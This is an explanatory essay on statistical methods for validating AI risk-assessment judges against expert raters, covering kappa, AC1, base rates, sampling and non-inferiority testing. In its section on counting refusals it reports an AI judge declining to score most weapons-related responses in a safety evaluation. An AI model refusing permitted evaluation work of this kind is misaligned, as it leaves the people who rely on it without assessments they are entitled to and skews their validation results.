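An AI can give the same answer every time and still disagree with experts. Thomas and colleagues tested this on 100 transcripts from krisenchat, a German crisis text line for young people. Four psychology-trained counsellors from the service's suicide prevention unit answered 16 yes/no questions about each transcript, such as whether the person had a suicide plan or heard voices. The answers add up to a score, which places the person at one of four risk levels. Mixtral-8x7B, an old and fairly small AI model, answered the same questions 30 times in each of nine settings, which combined three prompt styles with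 three temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is).

In one setting, with no examples in the prompt and a temperature of zero, the AI's 30 runs agreed perfectly on which transcripts were high-risk and which were very high-risk, with an alpha of 1.00 for each level. The experts' alphas for those levels were 0.63 and 0.76. But the AI correctly identified only 5% of the transcripts that the experts' majority ratings placed at high risk and 6% of those at very high risk. It consistently rated the rest too low.

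Perfect self-agreement is unimpressive here because a model at temperature zero gives almost the same output every time by design. A program that rated everyone low-risk would also agree with itself perfectly. Adding examples to the prompt raised the two detection rates to 48% and 31%, but the model still missed most of the people at greatest risk.

At temperature zero, agreement with the experts ranged from 0.30 to 0.78, depending on the prompt and the risk level. Thomas and colleagues describe it as moderate overall, but some of these figures are hard to interpret. For the setting that found only 6% of very high-risk transcripts, they report an agreement of 0.75 with the experts at that level. If a quarter of the transcripts were very high-risk, as the sample design intended, finding 6% of them with no false alarms would give an ordinary kappa of about 0.09.

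The paper's coefficient is alpha adjusted for how well the experts agreed with each other and how consistent the AI's runs were. The original alpha may have been calculated by pooling all the ratings. If so, with four experts and 30 AI runs, 435 of the 561 pairs compare the AI with itself, and perfect self-consistency could raise the result considerably. The experts' alpha of −0.02 for total scores also looks wrong, because the risk levels calculated from those totals have alphas of 0.63 to 0.91. Experts who agree that well on the levels can't disagree that much on the totals, so the error is probably in the calculation. Readers could resolve both questions if the paper included the unadjusted coefficients and a table of counts.

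Low consistency matters because an AI that contradicts itself can't reliably match anyone. When Thomas and colleagues asked the AI to reason step by step and raised the temperature from 0 to 1, its self-agreement about low-risk transcripts fell from 0.97 to 0.61. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that AI judges of written text can be inconsistent from one run to the next. An evaluator should therefore run the AI several times at the settings the product will use. If users will get the result of a single run, the main agreement figure should come from single runs too. A majority vote over 30 runs, which Thomas and colleagues used to measure detection rates, hides errors that a user would see.

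### Results by category

A single coefficient for all cases can hide the categories where the AI does badly. In the krisenchat study, the AI agreed with the experts almost perfectly about whether a person heard voices (0.91 to 0.97, depending on the prompt). For hopelessness, agreement was between 0.24 and 0.42, compared with 0.62 among the experts. Without examples in the prompt, the AI found only 4% of the suicide plans. An average over all 16 questions would weight hearing voices and having a suicide plan equally.

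Doshi had three AI judges rate how much harm 1,200 chatbot answers to patients' questions could do if the patient acted on them. The judges' agreement with one another, measured by alpha, was 0.48 for the overall severity of an answer. By category, alpha was 0.71 for dosage instructions, 0.66 for advice on how urgently to seek care, 0.62 for warnings against combining drugs and 0.53 for instructions to start, stop or change a treatment. It was only 0.31 for overconfident claims and 0.19 for advice involving high-alert medications, such as insulin. Clinicians' ratings were still to come, so these figures can show where AI ratings are unreliable, but not where they match experts' ratings.

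Doshi suggests that the judges did well where the rubric gave them specific wording to look for and badly where they needed clinical judgment. That fits the result for overconfidence but is less convincing for high-alert medications, which come from a published list. The judges may have disagreed about whether an answer gave advice about a listed drug or only mentioned it, or such advice may have been so rare that a few disagreements were enough to lower alpha. Anyone improving the rubric would have to look at the disputed answers to find out.

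Pooling can also make agreement look better than it is in any category. Suppose an expert and an AI each rate 90% of overdose calls and 10% of insomnia calls as high-risk, but their choices within each group are unrelated. They agree on 82% of the calls in each group (0.9² + 0.1²), which is what chance would produce, so kappa is zero for both groups. If the two groups are the same size, each rates half of all calls as high-risk. Chance agreement for the pooled calls is only 50%, so kappa rises to 0.64, even though the AI has shown only that it can tell an overdose from insomnia.

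Reporting agreement by category fixes this, as long as each category contains enough cases. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, used two AI judges to score models' responses to tests of dangerous behaviour. Two people also rated a sample of 95 responses without seeing the AI scores. Overall, kappa was 0.78 between the judge GPT-5.6-Luna and the human raters, and 0.82 between the two raters. This judge agreed with the raters more than they agreed with each other on cyberattacks (0.89 against 0.78), but less on manipulation (0.66 against 0.79). For loss of control, every comparison with the human raters gave a kappa of 1.00, but each was based on at most five responses.

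Evaluators should choose the categories before they see the results. Otherwise they could pick a grouping in which the AI does well. They should also set a separate limit for any category where errors would be especially harmful.

### How to count refusals

The other judge in Emmerson and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to score 12 of the 95 sampled responses. Its reported kappa of 0.79 with the human raters covers only the remaining 83. Ten of the refusals were among the 15 responses about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so the judge's kappa of 1.00 in that category rests on five responses. It gave the same rating as the human raters for a third of the 15.

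AI models tend to refuse the most alarming material, which is what a risk assessor most needs to rate. Leaving out refused cases therefore does more harm than it would if they resembled the others. Krippendorff's alpha makes the omission easy to overlook because it can treat a refusal as a missing rating, like a case that nobody had assigned to a particular expert.

A validation report should give the refusal rate for each category and the agreement on the cases the AI did rate. It should also give the agreement on all cases, counting each refusal according to how the product would handle it. If the product treats refused cases as high-risk, a refusal counts as a "high" rating. If refused cases pass through without a flag, it counts as a "low" rating, and is often a dangerous error. If they go to a human reviewer, the refusal isn't an error, but the report should include the reviewer's time.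 When nobody has decided how the product will handle refusals, the evaluator can calculate agreement twice, counting all refusals first as matches and then as mismatches. For the weapons category, this would give a range of 33% to 100%.

The same applies to answers in the wrong format. It also applies to cases where the evaluator asked again until the AI produced a rating, because someone using the product might not ask twice.

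### Cases with more than one defensible rating

The measures above assume that each rater has one answer per case. But a counsellor who reads "I can't do this anymore" may think that both moderate and high are reasonable ratings. Most studies use *forced choice*, which makes raters select one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) recommends asking raters to select every rating they consider reasonable, called a *response set*.

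Forcing raters to choose a single label can lead an evaluator to pick the wrong AI judge. Suppose experts and two AI judges, X and Y, rate 100 chatbot replies as safe or unsafe. Everyone agrees on 80 of them. For the other 20, the experts find both ratings reasonable but choose "safe" when they have to pick one. X also finds both reasonable but picks "unsafe". Y sees nothing wrong with these replies and picks "safe". On forced choice, Y agrees with the experts on all 100 replies and X on only 80. But if a company wants to block any reply that experts could reasonably consider unsafe, X will block all 20 borderline replies and Y will block none.

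Guerdan and colleagues compared the two approaches on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial language models. In the worst case, judges chosen for their forced-choice agreement with people performed 31% worse than judges chosen using response sets at filtering out undesirable text or estimating how common it was. The tasks involved qualities such as toxicity and factual consistency, not clinical risk. The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to model which other ratings people would have accepted, under a range of assumptions. The experiments show that forced choice can badly mislead an evaluator, but not how often it does so in risk assessment.

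The easiest remedy is to give experts and the AI the same rule for borderline cases, such as "if two levels seem reasonable, choose the higher". Where no such rule makes sense, the evaluator can collect response sets and compare, for each possible rating, the share of experts who accept it with the share of AI runs that do. Averaging the squared differences gives a measure that an AI can't improve by accepting every rating. Experts take longer to give response sets, but they may not need to do so for every case. In the experiments, 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to select judges almost as well as response sets for every item did.

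Response sets would also help explain disagreements like the one between Jafari's psychiatrists over chatbot boundaries, where one rater gave a 4 to replies that another gave a 2. If both would have accepted anything from 2 to 4, a rule for borderline cases could have led them to give the same score. If one would accept only a 4 and the other only a 2, they hold different standards, and an AI can match at most one of them.

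## Choosing cases and allowing for base rates

High-risk cases are usually rare, which affects measures of agreement. Suppose an AI assessor labels cases as high-risk or low-risk, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% against expert labels. The experts label 20 cases (2%) as high-risk in one set of 1,000, and 500 (50%) in another set of the same size. The table shows the expected results.

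| | 2% high-risk | 50% high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expert high, AI high | 16 | 400 |
| Expert high, AI low | 4 | 100 |
| Expert low, AI high | 49 | 25 |
| Expert low, AI low | 931 | 475 |
| Percent agreement | 94.7% | 87.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Positive predictive value | 25% | 94% |

The AI finds the same share of high-risk cases in both sets and raises false alarms at the same rate. Agreement is higher in the first set because nearly all of its cases are low-risk, and the AI is better at those. The positive predictive value is much lower there because the 49 false alarms (5% of 980 low-risk cases) outnumber the 16 correct flags (80% of 20 high-risk cases). A clinic that phoned everyone the AI flagged would make 65 calls to reach 16 high-risk people. That may be a good use of a nurse's time, but it would be unacceptable if each flag sent the police to someone's home.

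False alarms matter more when the harm is rarer. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues at Pinterest use a language model to estimate how often people see content that breaks the site's rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), they calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a model that wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will be wrong about half the time it flags something.

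A program that labels every case low-risk without reading it would agree with the experts on 980 of the 1,000 cases in the first set. Its 98% agreement rate is more than three percentage points higher than the real AI's, but its kappa is zero.

Rubrics with many separate risks make high agreement even easier to reach. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, checked 47,062 chatbot responses for eight behaviours that could harm users psychologically, such as claiming to have emotions. Although the researchers designed the prompts to provoke these behaviours, only 2.7% of the labels were positive, so a program that always answered "absent" would match 97.3% of them. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, give the example of people who may disagree about whether an ambiguous drawing shows a rabbit or a duck. If the checklist also asks about horses and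 whales, they will appear to agree closely, because they all mark those animals absent.

### The kappa paradox and Gwet's AC1

A kappa of 0.36 seems low for an AI that agrees with experts on 94.7% of cases. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the *kappa paradox*. In the first set, the experts label 98% of cases low-risk and the AI labels 93.5% low-risk, so ratings assigned at random in those proportions would agree 91.8% of the time. Kappa is the share of the remaining 8.2 percentage points that the AI achieves, which here is 2.9 points.

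The statistician Kilem Gwet considers this chance figure far too high. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008), he argues that agreement happens by chance only when at least one rater is guessing, and that raters guess on only some cases. Kappa's calculation treats every rating as a possible guess.

Gwet's alternative, *AC1*, assumes that a rater either knows the right answer or guesses by flipping a fair coin. When at least one of two raters guesses, they agree half the time, so chance agreement is half the share of such cases. Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet estimates it as 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average share of cases that the two raters label high-risk. The estimate is 0 if both raters put every case in the same category, and 1 if *p* is one half. Chance agreement is therefore 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the rest of the formula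 matches kappa's.

In the first set, *p* is the average of 2% and 6.5%, or 4.25%. Chance agreement is then 8.1% instead of 91.8%, so AC1 is (0.947 − 0.081) / (1 − 0.081), or 0.94.

| | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real AI, 2% high-risk | 94.7% | 0.36 | 0.94 |
| Always "low", 2% high-risk | 98% | 0 | 0.98 |
| Real AI, 50% high-risk | 87.5% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always "low", 50% high-risk | 50% | 0 | 0.20 |

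At the 2% base rate, AC1 gives a higher score to the program that never flags anyone than to the AI that finds 16 of the 20 high-risk cases. The program ignores the details of every case, but Gwet's formula estimates that guessing affected only about 4% of cases, because both raters flag so few people. In the balanced set, the same formula estimates that guessing affected 99% of the real AI's cases, because both raters use the two labels about equally often. This is almost the same as the assumption Gwet criticises in kappa, that guessing affects every case.

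Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that AC1's term for chance agreement, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is also how often two independent raters would disagree if each used the high-risk label at rate *p*. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which they find counterintuitive. In their example, two raters each label 90% of cases positive and disagree as often as those totals allow. They still agree on 80% of cases, which gives an AC1 of 0.76 and a kappa of −0.11.

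Defenders of AC1 reply that kappa can make good raters look incompetent. In Gwet's main example, two raters sort 125 people into positive and negative. They agree on 118, or 94.4%, but Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is slightly negative. Gwet writes that one would expect these raters to have high reliability. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends a measure such as AC1 whenever one of two outcomes makes up more than about 60% of cases.

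Gwet's example supports AC1 less than it first appears to. One rater labelled two people negative and the other labelled five, with no overlap. If the negatives are the people who need help, the raters have shown no ability to identify the same ones, and a coefficient near zero is a fair description. If the task is mainly to confirm that most people are positive, the 94.4% agreement may be what matters.

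*Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) contrasts Gwet's view with a 2002 statement by Kraemer and colleagues that high reliability is very difficult to achieve by any measure when the people being rated are very similar. On this view, a low kappa correctly reflects how hard it is to pick out a few unusual cases. Gwet's criticism still seems partly right, because the same AI gets a kappa of 0.36 in one population and 0.75 in another. Someone comparing these figures from two hospitals could wrongly conclude that the second had bought a better AI.

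AC1 is a poor main measure for an AI that has to find rare dangers, because it can be very high even when the AI finds none of them. Kappa avoids this fault, but neither coefficient shows which kind of error the AI makes. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example in which two new tests are compared with an established method, each on 572 people. Test A misses 19 of the 59 people who test positive by the established method, while Test B misses 1 of 41 but raises 19 false alarms. Both tests agree with the established method 96.5% of the time, and their counts give the same kappa (0.78) and AC1 (0.96).

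Alongside the table of counts, a validation report should give sensitivity and specificity as both fractions and percentages. The FDA guidance recommends calling them positive and negative percent agreement when the comparison method may itself be wrong, as expert judgment often is. A report can add kappa or AC1, but the evaluator should choose the coefficient before seeing the results. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which Gwet co-wrote, reports a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder. It calls the kappa "moderate" and the AC1 "substantial", using a verbal scale designed for kappa.

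### How few high-risk cases a sample may hold

The first set has 1,000 cases, but only 20 are high-risk, and the sensitivity of 80% is based on those 20. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 58% to 92%, so the AI might miss anywhere from 8% to 42% of high-risk cases. The table assumes that the AI finds 80% of the high-risk cases in each set. The intervals are score intervals, as in the FDA guidance.

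| High-risk cases | Random cases needed at a 2% base rate | High-risk cases found | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 250 | 4 | 38% to 96% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 50 | 2,500 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 500 | 25,000 | 400 | 76% to 83% |

The middle column gives averages. A random sample of 1,000 cases could easily contain only 13 high-risk ones, so an evaluator who needs at least 20 should plan for a larger sample.

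Few evaluators can pay experts to rate 25,000 cases. An *enriched sample*, which deliberately includes a higher proportion of high-risk cases than occurs in practice, gives an equally precise estimate of sensitivity with far fewer cases. The balanced set of 1,000 contains 500 high-risk cases, so its interval for sensitivity is as narrow as the one in the last row.

### Reweighting to the deployment base rate

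An enriched sample gives misleading figures for agreement and positive predictive value unless the evaluator adjusts them to the base rate where people will use the AI. If *b* is that base rate, then:

agreement = *b* × sensitivity + (1 − *b*) × specificity

positive predictive value = *b* × sensitivity / [*b* × sensitivity + (1 − *b*) × (1 − specificity)]

At a base rate of *b* = 0.02, the balanced set's sensitivity and specificity give an agreement of 0.016 + 0.931, or 94.7%. The positive predictive value is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.049), or 25%. To calculate kappa, the evaluator reweights the counts. High-risk cases make up 50% of the sample but 2% of deployment, so each counts as 0.02/0.50, or 0.04 of a case. Each low-risk case counts as 0.98/0.50, or 1.96 cases. Reweighting converts the balanced table back into the 2% table, which has a kappa of 0.36.

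The sample still needs plenty of low-risk cases. With 500 of them, the interval for specificity runs from 93% to 97%. Even an interval this narrow means that the positive predictive value at a 2% base rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 32%, if sensitivity is exactly 80%.

The evaluator also has to find high-risk cases before the experts have labelled any. One way is to sample more heavily from cases that the AI or another screening tool has flagged. Suppose the same AI flags 650 of 10,000 conversations. The experts rate half of the flagged conversations and a tenth of the others, without knowing which were flagged.

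| | Rated | High-risk according to the experts | Weight | Estimated high-risk cases among all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the AI | 325 | 80 | 2 | 160 |
| Not flagged | 935 | 4 | 10 | 40 |

Without weights, the AI appears to have found 80 of 84 high-risk cases, a sensitivity of 95%. Each case should count as 1 divided by its chance of selection, which gives 160 of 200, or 80%. This corrected estimate depends heavily on the four missed cases. If the experts had received two missed cases instead of four, it would have been 89%, and with seven it would have been 70%. Having experts rate more of the unflagged conversations would make the estimate more stable.

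Dobi and colleagues use the same principle at Pinterest. They select items for labelling based on each item's view count and the risk score another model gives it, then weight each item by the inverse of its selection probability. Every item has some chance of selection, including new ones without a risk score. This matters because weighting cannot correct for the absence of cases that had no chance of being sampled.

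If experts rate only flagged cases, their ratings can't be used to estimate sensitivity. Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their tests on outside datasets, where they checked only responses that a detector had flagged. In their main validation, AI labels agreed with one person's labels 92.4% of the time on a sample targeted to include more of the rare positives. They caution that this figure describes the sample, not the full set of responses. It would also be unfair to compare it with the 97.3% that a program could get on the full set by always answering "absent", since that program would do much worse on the targeted sample.

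All these adjustments require an estimate of the deployment base rate. The AI's own flag rate is a poor one, since the AI in the example flags 6.5% of cases when experts would label 2% high-risk. The *Rogan-Gladen correction* subtracts the expected false alarms:

base rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

This gives an estimated base rate of (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 2%. But if the true false positive rate were 4%, the estimate would be 3.3%, and if it were 6%, the estimate would be 0.7%. For rare harms, it is safer to have experts rate a random sample of cases from the setting where the AI will be used. If the base rate remains uncertain, the report can give the positive predictive value for several plausible base rates. For this AI, it would be 14% at a base rate of 1% and 46% at 5%.

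### Why sensitivity can change too

Reweighting assumes that the AI's sensitivity and specificity will be the same in deployment as in the sample. Experts' mistakes are one reason they may differ. In another example from the FDA guidance, a new test finds 40 of the 44 people an established method calls positive, or 90.9%. Four of those 44 are false alarms. If the study included four times as many healthy people, there would be 16 false alarms, and the new test would repeat only a quarter of them. It would then match 43 of 56 positives, or 76.8%, although neither test had become less accurate. An AI's sensitivity against expert labels could fall in the same way when it moves from a psychiatric ward to a general clinic.

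A larger problem is that some high-risk cases are much easier to recognise than others. Suppose the AI finds 95% of people who describe a suicide plan but only 50% of those who hint at one. If two thirds of high-risk people describe a plan, the AI's overall sensitivity is 80%. An evaluator whose enriched sample includes only high-risk people who describe a plan will measure 95%. The reweighting formula can't correct this, because it adjusts the number of high-risk cases but not the mix of obvious and subtle ones.

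Low-risk cases also vary in how hard they are to classify. If they all come from people asking about the weather, almost any AI will have excellent specificity. *Effects of disease severity distribution on the performance of quantitative diagnostic methods* notes that a sample of very ill and very healthy people can give an accuracy close to 100%. Accuracy was lower in its simulated sample of intermediate cases, although half the people in each sample had the disease.

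A test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rarer, according to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016). *Lessons learned from applying established cut-off values of questionnaires* describes a possible example. Earlier studies in high-prevalence settings had recommended two sets of cut-offs for somatic symptom disorder, in which physical symptoms cause excessive distress. Among ordinary primary care patients, 9% tested positive with one set and 23% with the other. These results were incompatible with the published sensitivity and specificity for one set and only partly compatible with those for the other.

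*AURA-Eval* shows how much the mix of easy and hard cases can affect a validation result. It tests AI agents that use tools to do things like send messages or delete files. The test stops an agent at a risky moment and prompts it for its next step, which AI judges then rate. To validate the judges, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) had three people independently label a set of these steps, including some on which the judges were unanimous and some on which they were split. The five judges' most common answer matched the human reference label on 76.5% of the 226 samples that had both. When all five judges gave the same answer, the match rate was 97.7%.

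When rating whether the agent's action was safe, the judges matched the human label in 66 of 84 samples (78.6%), and in 97.4% of the samples where they were unanimous. The second figure must be rounded from 37 of 38 or 38 of 39. That leaves 29 matches in 46 samples (63%) or 28 in 45 (62%) where the judges disagreed, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips.

The overall figure therefore depends on how often the judges are unanimous. The same judges would match people about 94% of the time if they were unanimous on 90% of the actions an evaluator cared about, and about 80% of the time if they were unanimous on half. A developer could fairly advertise the 97.4% only for a product that sends every split decision to a person, and would have to say how many decisions that is. The 97.4% also comes from so few samples that the lower end of its 95% interval is about 87%.

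Unanimous judges can also all miss the same thing, so unanimity is an imperfect sign that a case is easy. Evaluators can instead group cases by features they choose in advance, such as whether the person states a plan, or by how much the experts disagree. They should report sensitivity and specificity for each group, and how common the group is in deployment. They also need to keep the cases that divide the experts. In Patwardhan's study of Verily's triage assistant, dropping those cases would have raised the match with the physicians from 84% to 98%.

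## Testing whether the AI can stand in for an expert

To show that an AI assessor can stand in for an expert, a study has to make the same comparison for the AI as for an expert. Many studies instead compare the AI with a panel's average but compare the experts with one another.

### AI against consensus, expert against expert

Because averaging cancels out much of the error in individual ratings, an AI's agreement with a panel's average tends to be higher than the experts' agreement with each other, even if the AI is no better than they are. The fair benchmark is how well one expert agrees with the average of the *other* experts. Anyone who has the ratings can calculate this by leaving out each expert in turn. When a paper reports only the average correlation between pairs of experts, *r*, readers can estimate the benchmark. Suppose every pair of experts correlates at *r* and each expert's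 scores have a variance of 1. The covariance between one expert and the average of *k* others is then *r*, and the variance of that average is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the variance gives one expert's expected correlation with the average of *k* others:

*r* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*))

If *r* is 0.40, an expert's expected correlation is 0.54 with the average of 4 colleagues and 0.60 with the average of 15, even though the expert is equally good in each case. These estimates will be off if some experts are much more reliable than others, if they fall into opposing camps, or if their scores differ greatly in spread.

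In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026), 16 managers and an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, each scored ten AI-generated business recommendations from 1 to 5 on four criteria, for a total of 40 scores per rater. The average correlation between two managers was 0.158, while the AI judge's correlation with the managers' average scores was 0.715. The paper concludes that the AI judge aligns with the experts' overall opinion more consistently than any one expert aligns with another. However, its table shows that at least one pair of managers correlated at 0.88, so the conclusion doesn't hold for every pair.

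With *r* = 0.158 and *k* = 15, the formula gives a fair benchmark of about 0.34. The AI's correlation is still twice as high, so it probably tracked the managers' shared view better than a typical manager, but its advantage is much smaller than the published comparison suggests. The benchmark is rough because the paper uses rank correlations and the correlations between pairs of managers varied widely.

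A high correlation also doesn't make the AI a good substitute for a manager. Its average score was 3.53, compared with 4.58 for the managers, and only 57.5% of its scores were within one point of the managers' average. A company that acted on recommendations scoring 4 or more would make very different decisions using the AI's scores than using the managers' scores.

In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), two clinically trained raters and two AI judges assessed a chatbot's replies to people in distress. On whether a reply endorsed the user's view of events, the two people had a weighted kappa of 0.40 with each other, while the AI judges had 0.63 and 0.65 with the average of the two people's ratings. Chi and colleagues warn that this comparison is unfair and doesn't mean the AI judges outperformed the people.

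The formula is for correlations, but it can roughly estimate how well a third person with the same training would agree with the average of the first two. On endorsement, the estimate is about 0.48, which is below the AI judges. On how well a reply soothed the user, where the two people had a kappa of 0.80, it is about 0.84, well above the AI judges' 0.67 and 0.72. The AI judges' lead on endorsement is uncertain, because the two people's agreement of 0.40 has a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

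### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose an evaluator checks how often a physician and an AI match a panel's majority on the same 50 patients. The physician matches on 42 (84%) and the AI on 39 (78%). On 8 patients only the physician matches, and on 5 only the AI does. The difference isn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.58), but that doesn't justify a developer's claim that the AI performs as well as a physician. The study was too small to tell, because the 95% confidence interval runs from the AI doing 20 percentage points worse than the physician to 8 points better.

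A *non-inferiority test* requires the developer to show that the AI isn't worse than the expert by more than a margin fixed in advance. The AI passes only if the whole confidence interval is on the acceptable side of the margin. In this example, it fails with a margin of either 5 or 10 points. With 1,000 patients and the same proportions, the interval would run from about 9 to 3 points worse. The AI would then be significantly worse than the physician but still pass with a margin of 10 points. Whether this result is good enough depends on how the evaluator chose the margin.

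An *equivalence test* also sets a limit in the other direction. Chi and colleagues used one to compare how ordinary people rated replies that the chatbot wrote as a friend and as a therapist. A test had found no significant difference among the friend, therapist and default replies (*p* = 0.085). On a scale from 0 to 4, the friend and therapist replies were equivalent in desirability if a difference of up to 0.50 points counts as negligible, but not if the limit is 0.40. Researchers who set the limit after seeing such data could choose one that gave the result they wanted.

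The margin should depend on the consequences of errors. If a nurse line handles 1,000 calls a week, a loss of 5 percentage points means about 50 more calls a week are rated differently from how the panel would rate them. The people responsible for the nurse line can decide whether shorter waiting times justify that.

The margin also has to be smaller than the experts' lead over people without their training. If a receptionist matches the panel on 76% of calls and a physician matches it on 84%, a margin of 10 points would let the receptionist pass as a substitute for the physician.

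A narrower margin requires more patients. Suppose the AI is exactly as good as the physician and, as in the example, one matches the panel and the other doesn't for about a quarter of patients. To have an 80% chance of passing, the study then needs about 800 patients with a margin of 5 points, or about 200 with a margin of 10. An evaluator shouldn't widen the margin just because the budget covers only 200 patients.

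### The alt-test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduces the *alt-test*, a procedure for making the fair comparison that gives a yes-or-no result. The test requires at least two experts, preferably three or more, who have each rated at least 30 cases.

The evaluator leaves out one expert and checks, case by case, whether the AI's rating or that expert's is closer to the remaining experts' ratings. For categories, closeness is the share of remaining experts who gave the same rating, and for scores it depends on the distance from the remaining experts' scores. The evaluator then calculates the percentage of cases in which the AI was closer and the percentage in which the expert was closer, counting ties toward both.

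The AI "wins" against this expert if its percentage is significantly higher than the expert's percentage minus an allowance for how much cheaper and faster the AI is. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the human raters are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled workers such as trained students, and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers.

The evaluator repeats this for every expert. Running several tests makes a false win more likely, and the tests are not independent because the experts serve as one another's reference. The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction accounts for both problems by requiring smaller *p*-values. The share of experts the AI beats is its *winning rate*, and the AI passes if that rate is at least 50%.

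The table shows an invented example with 100 cases and an allowance of 0.2.

| Expert left out | AI closer to the other two | Expert closer | Equally close | *p*-value | AI wins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 15 | 75 | 0.002 | Yes |
| B | 12 | 14 | 74 | 0.0003 | Yes |
| C | 5 | 22 | 73 | 0.27 | No |

For expert A, the AI's percentage is 85% (10 + 75) and the expert's is 90% (15 + 75). Subtracting the allowance lowers the expert's percentage to 70%, which the AI exceeds. The AI wins against two of the three experts, which requires both *p*-values to be below about 0.018, so its winning rate is 67% and it passes.

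Yet each of the three experts was closer to the others more often than the AI was. The AI passes only because of the allowance, and with an allowance of 0.1 it wouldn't beat any of them. It also passes despite losing clearly to C, who may be the best expert on the panel. In the paper's experiments, nearly every AI passed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and nearly every AI failed when it was below 0.05.

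Giving the largest allowance to tasks done by experts is a reasonable way to save money, since experts' time costs the most. It suits risk assessment less well, where people often pay for experts because mistakes are dangerous. Calderon and colleagues say that evaluators can consider the harm from mistakes when choosing the allowance and can require a higher winning rate for high-stakes uses. An evaluator of a suicide-risk tool should do both instead of using the default values.

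A more serious problem with the basic alt-test is that when high-risk cases are rare, a program can pass while missing all of them. Suppose three experts agree that 2 of 100 patients are high-risk, and a program rates everyone as low-risk. The program ties with the left-out expert on 98 patients and loses on 2. Its percentage is 98% and the expert's is 100%, so it easily passes even with the smallest suggested allowance.

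Something similar happened in the paper's own data, where people rating the factual consistency of news summaries gave the top score 89% of the time. The only AI that passed the test for factual consistency was Mistral 7B, a small, old model that also gave the top score very often. Its scores across all the summary ratings barely correlated with people's (0.12). Calderon and colleagues propose giving the rarer ratings more weight when the labels are this unbalanced. An evaluator can also run the test separately on the cases that experts rate high-risk.

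Testing each kind of judgment separately is also useful. On images of skin lesions, all the AIs that could read images passed the tests for features involving colour, but they struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders, which can also be signs of melanoma. In a dataset on emotional support for queer young people, all six AIs passed the test for sensitivity, but all six failed on four of the other nine qualities. The models were from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

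If only one expert is available, the evaluator can compare how closely the AI and some less qualified people match that expert. This shows whether the AI is a better stand-in than those people, but not whether it is as good as a second expert. The result depends heavily on which people are chosen for the comparison.

### The AltRA-Test

In many hospitals, different clinicians assess different patients, so no expert rates enough of the same cases as the others for the alt-test to work. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, offer a test for this situation. The team includes all three authors of the alt-test. Their *AltRA-Test* needs at least three human ratings per case, but it doesn't matter who gave them. It works as follows:

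1. Draw a random sample of the cases, with replacement, so that some cases appear more than once and others not at all. The sample is as large as the original set.
2. For each case drawn, pick three of its human ratings at random. Make a copy of these and replace one rating in the copy with the AI's.
3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha, the chance-corrected measure of agreement, for the all-human ratings and again for the mixed ones.
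4. Subtract the human alpha from the mixed alpha and add the margin.
5. Repeat this a few hundred times. The AI passes if the result is above zero in at least about 95% of the repetitions.

Repeated sampling of this kind is called *bootstrapping*, and it shows how much the result could change with a different set of cases.

The margin depends on how much the people disagree. If *R* is the human alpha and *k* is the number of ratings per case used in the test, the default margin is 0.1 × (3/*k*) × (1 − *R*). With three ratings, the AI can increase disagreement (1 − *R*) by up to a tenth, so the margin is 0.04 when *R* is 0.60 and 0.07 when *R* is 0.30. The factor 3/*k* shrinks the margin for larger panels, because replacing one rating out of ten changes the panel's agreement less than replacing one out of three.

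The mixed panel's agreement can make the AI look closer to the experts than it is, because one of the three pairs in a panel of three consists of two people. If the AI uses each rating about as often as the people do, the mixed panel's alpha is roughly one third of the human alpha plus two thirds of the alpha between the AI and one person. The last column of the table uses this approximation.

| Agreement among the experts | Margin | Lowest passing agreement for the mixed panel | Lowest passing agreement between the AI and one expert |
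|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

These limits apply to a very large set of cases. In a smaller set, the AI has to do better because the test also allows for chance.

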